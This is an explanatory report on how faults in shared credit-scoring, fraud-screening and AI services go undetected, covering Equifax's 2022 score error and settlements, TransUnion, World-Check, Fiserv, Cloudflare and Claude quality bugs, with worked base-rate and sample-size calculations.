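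Fannie Mae itself obtained the corrected scores from Equifax for loans it had already bought through its automated approval software. It sent each lender a list of the loans whose scores had changed, and repriced them unless the lender objected within 45 days. For other loans, the lender had to obtain the corrected scores and submit them by 31 March 2023. Lenders did not have to reconsider any approval, and a loan remained eligible even if the corrected score was below the minimum.

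Mortgages also had some protection that other loans lacked, because US mortgage lenders usually obtain scores from all three bureaus and use the middle one. Suppose a borrower's correct scores are 665 from Equifax and 655 and 670 from the other two bureaus, so the middle score is 665. If the fault cuts the Equifax score to 640, the middle score becomes 655, and the 25-point error shrinks to 10. If the other two scores were both above 700, the fault would not change the middle score. A car lender that buys only an Equifax score would use a score that is 25 points too low.

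Fannie Mae's instructions settled what lenders owed Fannie Mae but did not require them to pass the saving on to borrowers. For that, Equifax relied on an offer to reimburse lenders and insurers that gave customers the interest rate or premium they should have had. In August 2022, Crabtree (2022), who ran Equifax's mortgage business, wrote to lenders that had bought scores through resellers, offering detailed reports on request. A lender seeking reimbursement had to email Equifax, which would then ask for the lender's own impact assessment and the status of its plans to compensate consumers.

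"Dozens" of lenders and insurers refunded customers and collected the money from Equifax, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Henry Obtains $485,000 from Equifax* (2024). New York's attorney general also said "dozens". Neither office gave the number of firms that Equifax had notified, so the share that gave refunds is unknown. But the server supplied mortgage lenders, car lenders and insurers across the country, so it must have served far more than dozens of firms.

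The terms of the offer help explain why so few lenders took it up. It reimbursed them for refunds they made after reviewing their March and April loans but, as the attorneys general describe it, not for the staff time. Lenders that did nothing kept the extra interest. For a small lender with a handful of affected loans, the review could easily cost more than the refunds.

Pennsylvania's settlement of March 2024 extended the offer for its residents until 31 December 2024. The state also urged lenders and insurers to review their loans and policies from spring 2022, but the settlement bound only Equifax. By then, borrowers whose lenders had not acted had been overpaying for almost two years.

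### Applicants whom lenders refused

The reimbursement offer was based on rates and premiums, so it could help only people who had a loan or a policy, not those whom a lender had wrongly refused. Fannie Mae's corrections could not help those people either, because they had no loan for it to buy.

Both states asserted that the fault had led lenders to refuse some people. Equifax advised anyone who thought it had affected a decision to contact the lender. To follow that advice in 2022, a refused applicant would have had to hear about the fault in the news, remember applying within those three weeks and guess that the lender had used an Equifax score. The lender was better placed to act because it knew whom it had refused and could ask Equifax for corrected scores, but none of the settlements required any lender to do so.

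### What Equifax paid

| Payment | Amount | Where the money goes | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pennsylvania, March 2024 | $485,000 | $470,000 to the state treasury, $15,000 for the cost of the investigation | The scoring fault |
| Federal penalty, January 2025 | $15 million | The CFPB's Civil Penalty Fund | The scoring fault and several unrelated violations |
| New York, 2025 | $725,000 | Penalties, plus restitution for dozens of people | The scoring fault |
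| Class settlement, awaiting final approval | $100 million | People who file a claim, after lawyers' fees and costs | The scoring fault |

These sums exclude the reimbursements to lenders. In the two state settlements and the class settlement, Equifax denied breaking the law. It consented to the federal order without admitting or denying the findings.

Pennsylvania and New York each obtained about $9.50 per resident with a lowered score, but very little of it went to those residents. In New York, Newsday reports, restitution was for dozens of people who had paid Equifax directly for its services during the three weeks. The federal penalty is hard to compare with these amounts because most of the CFPB's order concerns how Equifax handled consumers' disputes about their files, which numbered about 765,000 a month. The CFPB's summary of the case, *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services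 LLC*, also lists failures to block information that came from identity theft. The order contains no separate payment to people with wrong scores.

The regulators also demanded changes to how Equifax releases software. Under the CFPB's order, the company must review any change that could materially affect consumers' files or reports before it goes live, and monitor the results afterwards. New York also required it to check incident reports from customers at least once a week, which makes sense if lenders were likely to see odd scores before Equifax did.

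The class action is the only route to compensation that does not depend on a lender acting. It survived an early challenge in September 2023, when Judge Leigh Martin May dismissed the negligence claim but let the claims under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act proceed. The negligence claim failed because the consumers could not identify a duty of care that Equifax owed them (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023, *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss*). The judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs.

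Hurley (2026), in *Deadline nears to claim payment from Equifax's $100M credit score settlement*, reported on 30 November that people had until 28 December 2026 to file claims. The judge will hold the final hearing on 22 January 2027. No one will receive money until she approves the settlement and any appeals are over.

The $100 million fund comes to $25 for each of the 4 million people in the class. Levine (2026), in *Equifax $100M Credit Score Error Settlement*, reports that the consumers' lawyers will ask for up to a third of the fund plus $500,000 in expenses, which would leave about $16.50 each before administrative costs. Only people who file a claim will be paid, and the lawyers expect payments of $95 to $280, which implies that about 6% to 17% of the class will claim. Equifax does not get back any unclaimed money.

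Every claimant will receive the same amount, whether their score rose by two points or they lost a mortgage, and nobody can claim more by documenting a loss. Anyone with a large loss who wanted to recover more had to leave the settlement by 27 November 2026 and sue individually. Those who stayed in give up their claims over the error even if they never ask for the money.

Equal shares are reasonable given the missing records. To pay people according to their losses, the administrator would have to reopen decisions at every lender that had bought a score from the server, which could cost more than the payments themselves when each is only a few hundred dollars. But under equal shares, the people who suffered most get far less than they lost.

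### A fault that stayed in the files

A second Equifax coding error, in March 2022, duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. While removing them, Equifax discovered 10,000 more, some dating back to the start of 2020.

The scoring fault ended when the code was corrected, because it hadn't changed the credit files. The duplicates stayed in the files after that, and any score a lender bought while they remained could count the same debt twice. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that Equifax has agreed to remove the duplicates as part of a separate $2.2 million settlement, for which the court scheduled a final hearing on 6 October 2026.

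### Upstart's model and the missing right answer

Somebody could recover the correct result after both Equifax errors, but a 2025 case at Upstart had no correct result to recover. Upstart is a US company whose AI model assesses applicants for loans that banks, credit unions and investors fund. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, Upstart (2025) told analysts that its risk models had reacted to signs of economic stress by cutting approvals and raising interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, while the number of applications passed two million.

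The company arranged 428,056 loans in the quarter, about 69,000 fewer than it would have at the previous quarter's rate. Not all of that shortfall was due to error, since some applicants probably turned down a more expensive offer and some of the refusals may have been right.

Upstart's own accounts differ on whether anything went wrong. In its results release of 4 November, Upstart (2025) described its AI platform as "performing exactly as designed". The same day its chief executive, Dave Girouard, acknowledged to investors that the model was "overreacting", according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed the change partly to real volatility in the economy and the rest to the model's design and to sampling variance, the chance variation that comes from estimating with limited data. An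 analyst at the investment bank Jefferies found the explanation confusing because it did not match the wider market.

Upstart runs the whole process from application to offer, so it should have many of the records that were scattered between Equifax and its lenders. It could rerun the summer's applications through a less sensitive version of the model, but someone would first have to decide how strongly a lending model should react to a modest rise in economic risk. Lenders can reasonably disagree about that, whereas the Equifax error concerned the current date, which was not in dispute.

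Gu said the signals had recently returned to normal. Investors learned of the episode from the quarterly figures, and Upstart's shares fell 14.8%. An applicant whom the model rejected in August had no comparable figures and could not have known that the same application might have succeeded in May.

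## Errors in shared fraud and screening tools

A fraud tool that rarely makes mistakes can still stop more honest customers than thieves, because it checks everyone who makes a payment and almost all of them are honest. Tools that compare names with lists of terrorists have a more extreme version of this problem, because hardly anyone they check is on a list. The imbalance is smaller in lending, where a fair number of applicants will not repay.

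### From a payment to a block

Suppose a customer orders £100 of clothes from a small online shop. The shop's software sends the order details to the vendor of its fraud tool, which compares them with records pooled from all the shops using the tool. Someone may have used the same device to try six cards elsewhere in the past hour, or another shop may have reported the address after a fraud. A model trained on past payments turns these signals into a score. If the score is beyond the shop's cut-off, the software refuses the order, holds it for review or asks the customer for more proof of identity.

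ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare outage analysis* (2025) describes the same sequence in a tool that distinguishes human website visitors from automated ones. The tool combines several detection methods into one score, then admits, challenges or rejects the visitor.

Shops pay for shared fraud tools because the vendor pools data from many shops. One shop may see a stolen card once, while the vendor may see it used at twenty shops in an afternoon. But pooling also spreads mistakes. If one shop wrongly reports an honest customer as a thief, every other shop that uses the tool may start refusing that customer.

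### Eleven honest customers for each fraud

A false positive is a legitimate payment or person that a tool flags. Suppose that 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that a tool blocks 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones. Among 100,000 payments, it blocks 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. It therefore blocks about 11 legitimate payments for each fraud it catches, and about 92% of the payments it blocks are legitimate.

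The general formula is

legitimate payments blocked per fraud caught = f(1 − b) ÷ (d × b)

Here b is the share of all payments that are fraudulent (the base rate), f is the share of legitimate payments the tool flags, and d is the share of frauds it catches. The base rate matters as much as the tool's quality, as the table shows for 100,000 payments.

| Situation | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments blocked | Blocked per fraud caught |
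| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 90 | 999 | 11 |
| Fraud is ten times as common | 900 | 990 | 1.1 |
| Fraud is ten times as rare | 9 | 1,000 | 111 |
| The tool flags only 0.1% of legitimate payments but catches only 60% of frauds | 60 | 100 | 1.7 |

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The tool in the example classifies 99.0% of payments correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly.

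A shop may still want a tool that refuses 11 honest orders for each fraudulent one it stops. If the shop sends a £100 order to a thief and has to refund the card's owner, it loses what it paid for the goods. At a profit margin of 5%, that loss is £95, and refusing 11 honest orders of the same size loses £55 in profit, so the tool saves the shop money. At a margin of 10%, the shop saves £90 but gives up £110. The break-even margin is about 8%, before counting customers who never come back. The calculation also leaves out what refused customers lose, because the shop doesn't bear that loss.

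### Why false positives are hard to correct

People often do not learn why a tool stopped them. Firms have reason to keep this secret, since an explanation would also help thieves avoid the same signal next time. But without one, an honest person cannot point to the mistake. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, argues in *Written testimony Fraud in Focus* (2025) that overaggressive fraud algorithms shut innocent people out of their bank accounts. It adds that overly broad programmes under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, keep those people from understanding what happened.

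A block also removes the evidence that would show it was wrong. When a tool lets a fraud through, the card's owner usually complains, and the vendor learns of the mistake. A blocked payment never happens, so nobody complains to the card company, just as nobody learns whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The problem gets worse if the vendor counts every blocked payment as a fraud when it trains the next version. In the example, the new training data would contain 1,099 supposed frauds (the 1,089 payments the tool blocked and the 10 frauds it missed), of which 999 would be honest payments.

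The vendor could test its blocks by letting a small random share of flagged payments through. Out of 10 million payments, the tool would flag 108,900. Releasing 1% of those would let through about 1,000 honest payments and 90 frauds, and somebody would have to pay for the frauds. A single small shop has too few flagged payments to learn much this way.

A refusal can also lead to further refusals. If the tool treats several recent refusals as a warning sign, an honest customer who is wrongly blocked and then tries other shops that use the tool will look more suspicious each time. The only way out may be to buy from a shop that uses a different vendor, but the customer does not know which vendor any shop uses.

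### TransUnion's name-matching alert

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, began selling an add-on to its credit reports called OFAC Name Screen Alert. OFAC is the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that lists people American firms may not do business with, including suspected terrorists. The US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* lists banks, landlords and car dealerships among the buyers of TransUnion's reports.

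The alert came from matching software, not a scoring model. TransUnion had obtained the software from another vendor, and it compared only names, according to Midpage's *Sergio Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), a summary of the appeal court's ruling. If one applicant in a million were on the list and one in 10,000 merely had a similar name, the software would flag about 100 applicants by mistake for each one it flagged correctly. TransUnion could have avoided most of these mistakes by also comparing dates of birth, where the list gave them.

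In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, and staff told him that he was on the government's "terrorist list", but his name was only similar to one on the list. TransUnion's *Petitioners appendix* (2020), which reproduces the appeal court's opinion, recounts that the salesman would not check whether Ramirez was on the list or give him a copy of the report. He told Ramirez to contact TransUnion, and after another hour the dealership sold the car to Ramirez's wife on her own application. Ramirez then rang the Treasury to ask how to remove the alert.

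Requesting his credit file would not have helped him much. When people asked for their files between January and July 2011, TransUnion left the alert out of the file and sent a separate letter naming the possible matches. The letter did not include the summary of rights that federal law requires, or clear instructions for disputing the match.

Ramirez sued on behalf of the 8,185 people in that position. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that wilfully breaks the rules owes each consumer $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, and a jury can add punitive damages. The jury awarded $60 million, about $7,300 each, and the appeal court cut that to $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

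On 25 June 2021 the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four and sent the case back, holding that only people whom a company's violation had concretely harmed could claim damages in federal court (SCOTUSblog, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, 2021). Both sides had agreed that, during the seven months, TransUnion sent other businesses reports containing the alert for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. Those 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 could not, because the alert had stayed inside TransUnion (Midpage, *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*).

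The majority's position has some logic, because an alert that no dealership saw cannot have stopped anyone from buying a car. But all 8,185 people had the same kind of wrong alert from the same software. The two groups differed in whether a business had bought a report on them in those seven months, which neither TransUnion nor the person on file controlled. A vendor that puts a wrong flag on a person's record may therefore owe that person nothing in federal court until it sells the flag to someone.

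### The Finsbury Park Mosque and World-Check

World-Check is a subscription database of people and organisations that may present a risk of crime, corruption or terrorism. Thomson Reuters owned it in the 2010s, and 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks used it, according to Middle East Eye's *London mosque launches legal case to be taken off terrorism database*. Because World-Check is a collection of profiles, the error in this case was a wrong entry that any bank checking the database could find.

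In 2014 HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London by letter that it fell outside the bank's "risk appetite" and that the bank would close its account. Many other banks then refused the mosque as a customer, according to the law firm Brett Wilson (2017). The mosque did not know that World-Check, a screening database, had placed it in its terrorism category. It found out only after the journalist Peter Oborne uncovered the listing in July 2015.

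Finsbury Park mosque sued Thomson Reuters for libel in March 2016. The company's profile of the mosque had alleged grounds to suspect continuing links to terrorism, although the mosque had operated entirely lawfully since 2005, according to the media-law blog Inforrm (2017). In February 2017 Thomson Reuters apologised in court, admitted that it was wrong to put the mosque in the terrorism category, and agreed to pay damages and legal costs. Press Gazette's *Thomson Reuters pays damages to Finsbury Park mosque* (2017) describes the damages as undisclosed, while IBTimes UK's *Businessmen, royal families, charities sue over Thomson Reuters terror database list* (2017) puts them at £10,000.

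The settlement establishes that the entry was wrong, but not how much it influenced each bank. HSBC never gave a specific reason for closing the account, and the closure may have put off some of the later banks. Still, a common database is a plausible reason for so many refusals. The mosque's claim was against Thomson Reuters, so the apology did not oblige any bank to open an account.

Other people may have had the same experience. Between 25 and 30 contacted the mosque's lawyers because they believed they were in the database. Middle East Eye's *UK mosque wins apology over 'terrorism' database listing* reports that several other Muslim individuals, organisations and charities lost bank accounts at about the same time, and that the mosque's lawyer thought hundreds of claims might follow. These figures come from the claimants' side and include people who only suspected that World-Check listed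 them.

### Fiserv and the credit unions

Fiserv is a US company that runs account systems and online banking for small financial institutions. It had as many as 12,000 clients in 2019, according to Axios' *Fintech firm Fiserv sued over alleged security lapses and pervasive bugs* (2019). At least eight credit unions, which are member-owned lenders similar to small banks, have sued it separately over security on its platforms. The dispute concerns identity checks, such as the second proof of identity that an online bank asks for after a password, rather than a scoring model. No ruling so far has decided whether the credit unions' allegations are true.

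| Credit union | Filed | Latest reported position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bessemer System | 2019 | Settled in 2024 |
| U.S. Court House SDNY | By 2023 | Settled in 2023 |
| Cencap | June 2025 | Judge refused an emergency order; since settled |
| Self-Help | December 2025 | Judge refused an emergency order; case continuing in June 2026 |
| FiCare | January 2026 | Request to restrict Fiserv's checks open on 1 October 2026 |
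| Polam | March 2026 | Judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2026 |
| Educational & Governmental Employees | March 2026 | Continuing in June 2026 |
| Midwest Family | By June 2026 | Continuing in June 2026 |

The recent suits allege that Fiserv promised to protect the credit unions' information as well as it protects its own, but gave them weaker controls. CU Times' *List of CUs Suing Fiserv for Alleged Security Lapses Grows by Three* (2026) reports that most of the credit unions have less than $80 million in assets, with the exception of Self-Help, which has $2.1 billion. The similar complaints are weaker evidence of a common defect than they would otherwise be, because one lawyer, Charles Nerko, represents many of the credit unions. His firm specialises in disputes between credit unions and their vendors.

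FiCare gives the most concrete account of losses. It says that hackers began taking over members' accounts in 2024 and stole hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Banking Dive's summary of the complaint, FiCare repaid the members, but Fiserv did not repay FiCare. FiCare also alleges that in December 2025 Fiserv announced a charge for a security upgrade and gave customers until March to sign a new agreement. Polam similarly alleges that Fiserv tried to make it buy a replacement security product while it was still under contract.

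In September 2026 FiCare also alleged that Fiserv's checks had wrongly lifted blocks placed on members' cards after suspected fraud (Pape, 2026, *Fiserv call center reactivated stolen cards, lawsuit alleges*). Five others had reported the same problem. Base rates help explain why such a check exists. If 999 of every 1,089 blocked payments are honest, a vendor needs a quick way to release them, but a check that is too lenient also releases fraudulent payments that the fraud tool had correctly blocked. If the vendor runs one check for all its customers, that weakness affects all of them.

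Fiserv denies the allegations. It argues FiCare's contract does not require any particular kind of authentication, and it told the court in Cencap's case that the credit union had reported no security incidents or concerns in more than nine years. It accuses Self-Help of manufacturing a crisis to avoid the fees for leaving. Self-Help had taken over a smaller credit union that was a Fiserv client and, Fiserv says, no longer wanted the services. On the card blocks, Fiserv says FiCare could have turned on one-time passcodes (Pape (2026), in *Fiserv, FiCare clash over passcodes in card-freeze fight*).

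A firm that deploys a tool chooses its own cut-off, so it seems fair to hold the firm responsible for that choice. Responsibility is less clear when a vendor leaves a security option off by default, especially if the customer is a small credit union that bought the service because it had few security staff. The answer depends partly on contracts, which often cap what a vendor owes. US supervision of credit unions' vendors also has gaps.

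The courts have so far made only preliminary decisions. In June 2025 a Connecticut judge refused Cencap an emergency order because Cencap had used Fiserv's product since 2016 and could not show immediate, irreparable harm. CU Times' *Judge Denies Restraining Order Against Fiserv in Credit Union Security Dispute* (2025) reports that Cencap had not claimed any actual breach or fraud. A North Carolina judge later refused Self-Help a similar order.

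Polam did better when a federal judge in Los Angeles let eight of its claims proceed on 18 June 2026, the first decision on a request to dismiss in this group of suits (Dautner (2026), in *Judge rules against Fiserv*). Polam wants damages, its payments back, and orders that Fiserv improve its safeguards and not charge exit fees, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Denies Fiserv Motion to Dismiss Credit Union Lawsuit*. The ruling allows Polam to gather evidence, but each of the other credit unions still has to bring or settle its own case. In February, Fiserv asked a Florida judge to dismiss FiCare's suit (Law360's *FiCare Federal Credit Union v. Fiserv Solutions, LLC* (2026)).

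### Recent failures of shared screening systems

There appears to be no public account from 2025 or 2026 of a payment-fraud model that itself gave wrong scores at many firms, though two incidents in 2025 come close. The lack of reports is weak evidence that it never happened, because a shop that loses a few extra orders has little to report and a vendor has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

In August 2025 PayPal's filter for fraudulent direct debits reportedly failed, and unchecked payment requests reached banks across Europe, particularly in Germany. Banks reported millions of suspicious debits and stopped payments. The BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'* cites the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung's figure of about €10 billion in blocked payments. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* cites a banking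 source who gave Reuters a much wider range, from hundreds of millions to billions.

PayPal described the cause as a temporary service interruption, so its filter appears to have gone down rather than scored payments wrongly. The false positives came from banks, which could no longer rely on PayPal's filtering and held up honest payments too. Merchants were the main victims because they received money from legitimate debits late (it-daily's *Payment transactions affected throughout Europe*). PayPal apologised and promised to pay all legitimate merchant transactions in full, according to FinTech Global's *PayPal faces disruption in Germany over security concerns* (2025).

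On 18 November 2025, a model gave wrong scores to many firms, though it screened for bots (automated visitors) rather than payment fraud. The internet company Cloudflare uses machine learning to score every request that passes through its network, and its customers can block visitors based on the score. Cloudflare (2025) traced the fault to a change in database permissions, which filled the model's input file with duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits the model uses to make a prediction, and the software could accept no more than 200.

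The fault began to affect customers at 11:28 UTC. Customers on Cloudflare's newer system got error pages. The older system kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers there who blocked bots by score turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing. Cloudflare first suspected an attack, and restored an earlier version of the file by 14:30.

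The Cloudflare fault lasted about three hours, compared with about three weeks at Equifax. An automated test caught it within minutes, and the error pages made it obvious. If every customer had been on the older system, the fault would have appeared as a rise in blocked visitors at firms that had asked Cloudflare to block some, and finding the cause would probably have taken longer. Cloudflare has not published how many people the zero scores turned away.

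## Who is in a position to notice the error

A wrong score looks like any other score, so a firm usually notices a fault only when a rate, such as its refusal rate, changes. Suppose a small lender normally refuses 20% of its applicants, and a faulty release of the model raises that to 26%. Whether the lender can detect the change depends mainly on how many applications it receives.

### Nine months for one lender, seven hours for a vendor

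A lender with 40 applications a month expects 8 refusals at the old rate and about 10 at the new one. Chance alone typically moves the monthly count by two or three, so one month's figures settle nothing. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of applications needed to tell a real change from chance:

N = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

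Here p₀ is the normal refusal rate, which the lender must already know, and p₁ is the new rate. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a change from p₀ to p₁.

1. For the old rate, √(0.20 × 0.80) = 0.400, and 1.96 × 0.400 = 0.784.
2. For the new rate, √(0.26 × 0.74) = 0.439, and 0.84 × 0.439 = 0.369.
3. The sum is 1.153. Dividing it by the change, 0.06, gives 19.2.
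4. The square of 19.2 is about 369.

The lender therefore needs about 369 applications, which take nine months to arrive. A vendor that sees the decisions of 1,000 such lenders receives about 55 applications an hour, counting nights and weekends, so it has enough in under seven hours. The table gives the same calculation for other changes.

| Refusal rate rises from 20% to | Applications needed | One lender, 40 a month | Vendor, 40,000 a month |
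| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22% | 3,207 | Over 6 years | 2.4 days |
| 26% | 369 | 9 months | Under 7 hours |
| 30% | 137 | 3.4 months | 2.5 hours |
| 40% | 36 | 4 weeks | 40 minutes |

Nine months is an optimistic figure. If the lender has to estimate its normal refusal rate from past applications, it needs about 770 applications from before the change and 770 from after, or 19 months of each. It also has to assume that the same sort of people are applying, but a new advert could bring in weaker applicants and raise refusals even if the model has no fault.

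The Equifax fault lasted about three weeks, and this lender would receive 28 applications in that time. Ten or more refusals would look unusual, but with a refusal rate of 26%, the lender would have only a one in six chance of seeing that many.

Testing more often doesn't help much, because each test can raise a false alarm. A lender that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If 1,000 lenders tested a sound model in the same month, about 50 would report a problem, and the vendor would have some reason to ignore them.

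Lenders can detect an error a little sooner by watching scores instead of refusals, because a refusal records only which side of the cut-off a score fell on. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 points, a fall of 16 points in every score would raise the refusal rate from 20% to 26%. A test on the average score needs about 196 applications to detect that fall, roughly half as many as a test on refusals. The small lender would still take five months to receive that many.

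### What the vendor cannot see

The seven-hour figure for the vendor assumes that it sees the lenders' decisions, but a vendor that sells scores often sees only the scores. It can track the share of scores below 640, for example, but without the lenders' cut-offs it can't work out how many people they refused.

Any complaints also go to the lender. A refused applicant with a clean credit file may tell the lender that the decision makes no sense. The lender may dismiss this as a customer's disappointment, and then the vendor never hears of it.

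A vendor's overall totals can also hide a fault that affects only some customers, as they hid the failing positions at pymetrics, the hiring vendor. Suppose refusals rise from 20% to 26% at ten of the vendor's 1,000 lenders and stay the same at the rest. The overall rate rises only from 20% to 20.06%, and the vendor would need about 3.5 million applications, more than seven years' worth, to detect the change from the total. The ten lenders together receive 400 applications a month, so the vendor could detect the fault in four weeks if it knew to group them.

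Averages can also hide a fault that raises some scores and lowers others, as the Equifax fault did. The errors partly cancel, so the average score and the refusal rate may hardly change while thousands of individual scores are wrong.

### Why refused applicants leave no record

Repayments can later reveal only the scores that were too high. An applicant whose score was too low doesn't get the loan, and so has no chance to prove the score wrong by repaying it.

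Wrong refusals can make a lender's results look better. Suppose a lender using a sound model would approve 800 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 32, or 4%, would default. A fault in the model makes the lender refuse 60 of those 800, all close to the cut-off, including 6 who would have defaulted. The lender now has 740 loans and 26 defaults, a rate of 3.5%. Its manager would see a safer loan book and have no reason to call the vendor.

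Most of the data can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) reports that the US online lender LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012 and refused 337,277 of them, or 86%. Collecting more of the same records does not solve the problem. In an example adapted from Mansouri, a lender knows the outcome for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those repaid. A rule that predicts everybody will repay and a rule that predicts nobody will are each wrong half the time on these records. If all the refused applicants would have repaid, the first rule is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants and the second for 87.5%. If none would have, the figures are reversed, but the lender's records are the same.

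Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured how far this misleads lenders. In their simulation, a score tested only on previously accepted borrowers appeared to let through 1.4% bad loans, but the true figure among new applicants was 21%. They also had records from the micro-lender Monedo, including a rare sample of loans approved at random. On these real loans, testing on accepted borrowers alone misjudged the score's AUC by about 0.12. That is a large error, because AUC, which measures how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones, runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants also misrepresented the fairness of lending algorithms.

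Kozodoi and colleagues cut the error to about 0.01 by estimating the likely outcomes of refused applicants from an existing score and including them in the test. The method works less well when the existing score is biased, but in their simulations it still beat ignoring refused applicants. A lender looking for a fault in a shared score would need estimates from a different score, because the faulty one would mark wrongly refused people as likely defaulters.

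Real outcomes are better evidence. A lender can approve a few applicants below its cut-off and see who repays, much as a fraud vendor can release a few flagged payments. It can learn more by choosing those applicants carefully. Mansouri hid known loan outcomes and then recovered about 16% of them. Picking the most informative cases removed a median 61% of the uncertainty being measured, compared with 16% for a random pick. A lender can also check, more cheaply, the credit records of refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere. But if every lender buys the same faulty score, they may all have refused the same applicants, leaving no such loans to check.

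### A vendor that had the data and still took weeks

Anthropic develops the Claude language models, runs most of its own service and sees a very large number of requests. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three infrastructure bugs nevertheless degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August the company changed how it spread its traffic, which raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. By then there were two more bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

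Users' reports conflicted because the error affected some of them much more than others. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Later requests from those users were likely to go to the same wrong server, so a few people were badly affected. The routing error was far rarer for customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. On Google's platform it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a customer there could truthfully have reported no problems.

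Anthropic gives several reasons why its own checks missed the problem. Its tests didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. And when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

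The first bug would have been hard to find from test results. Suppose a test normally has a 20% failure rate and the bug raised that to 70% on the requests it reached. If the bug reached 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate would have risen from 20% to 20.4%. By the sample-size formula, the company would have needed about 79,000 test questions to detect that change reliably.

Users started complaining in early August, and Anthropic began investigating late that month. It deployed a fix for the routing bug on 4 September, 30 days after introducing the bug. According to the status notices in its *Model output quality* (2025), it had identified the causes and acted on each by 12 September, about five weeks after the first complaints. Equifax, by comparison, began investigating five days after its faulty release.

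Something similar happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes made on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. The first was a choice to have the model reason less by default. The second contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, leaving it without the reasons for its actions. The third was an instruction to write shorter answers, which made the model's code worse. Each change affected different users at different times. Employees' own use and the company's tests did not at first reproduce the problems, and two unrelated internal changes hid the bug in the second change from staff. The company says specific, reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. Fortune (2026) reports complaints that the company had "gaslit" its customers.

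OpenAI also relied on user reports in May 2026, when it investigated complaints that its GPT-5.5 model was performing worse. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices, dates the start of the investigation to 15 May and the first remedy to about eight hours later. The notices don't include the date the fault began.

These companies' users could notice errors, since programmers can see that code doesn't run and anybody can see Thai characters in an English answer. But an applicant who scores 630 instead of 655 sees nothing odd, so a credit vendor cannot expect users' reports to make up for weak tests.

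### Ways to pool the evidence

The vendor can monitor the distribution of its scores, broken down by customer, region and type of applicant. This would have caught Upstart's fall in approvals quickly, because detecting a drop from 23.9% to 20.6% takes about 1,300 applications and Upstart was receiving that many in under two hours.

A far more sensitive check is to score the same people with the old and new versions and compare the results, so each person serves as their own baseline. About 12% of the mortgage scores from the Equifax server were wrong. If the share was the same on the first day, a comparison of 50 randomly chosen files would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one changed score. Only the vendor could have run this comparison, because only the vendor had both versions and the files.

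Canary tests send the same cases to a model at regular intervals and check whether the output changes. Outsiders can run them on language models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 live services for over four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next words, and tested whether the averages shifted more than chance would explain. They found 36 likely changes across 147 services from six of the providers, a little over one per service per year. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year for each service, at one vendor's prices.

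Only about 23% of the services on one large marketplace reveal the probabilities their models assign to possible next words. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a test that needs only the model's answers. It uses prompts for which two possible first words are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks. They easily found such prompts on most of the 131 services they tried. A lender could use the same idea by choosing test cases that score right at its cut-off.

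Both methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. They are also harder to apply to credit bureau scores than to fraud tools. A fraud tool scores whatever order a shop sends it, so a shop could resend the same fifty orders every morning. A credit bureau scores the file it holds on a real person, which changes over time, so a lender would need the bureau to maintain test files that stay the same.

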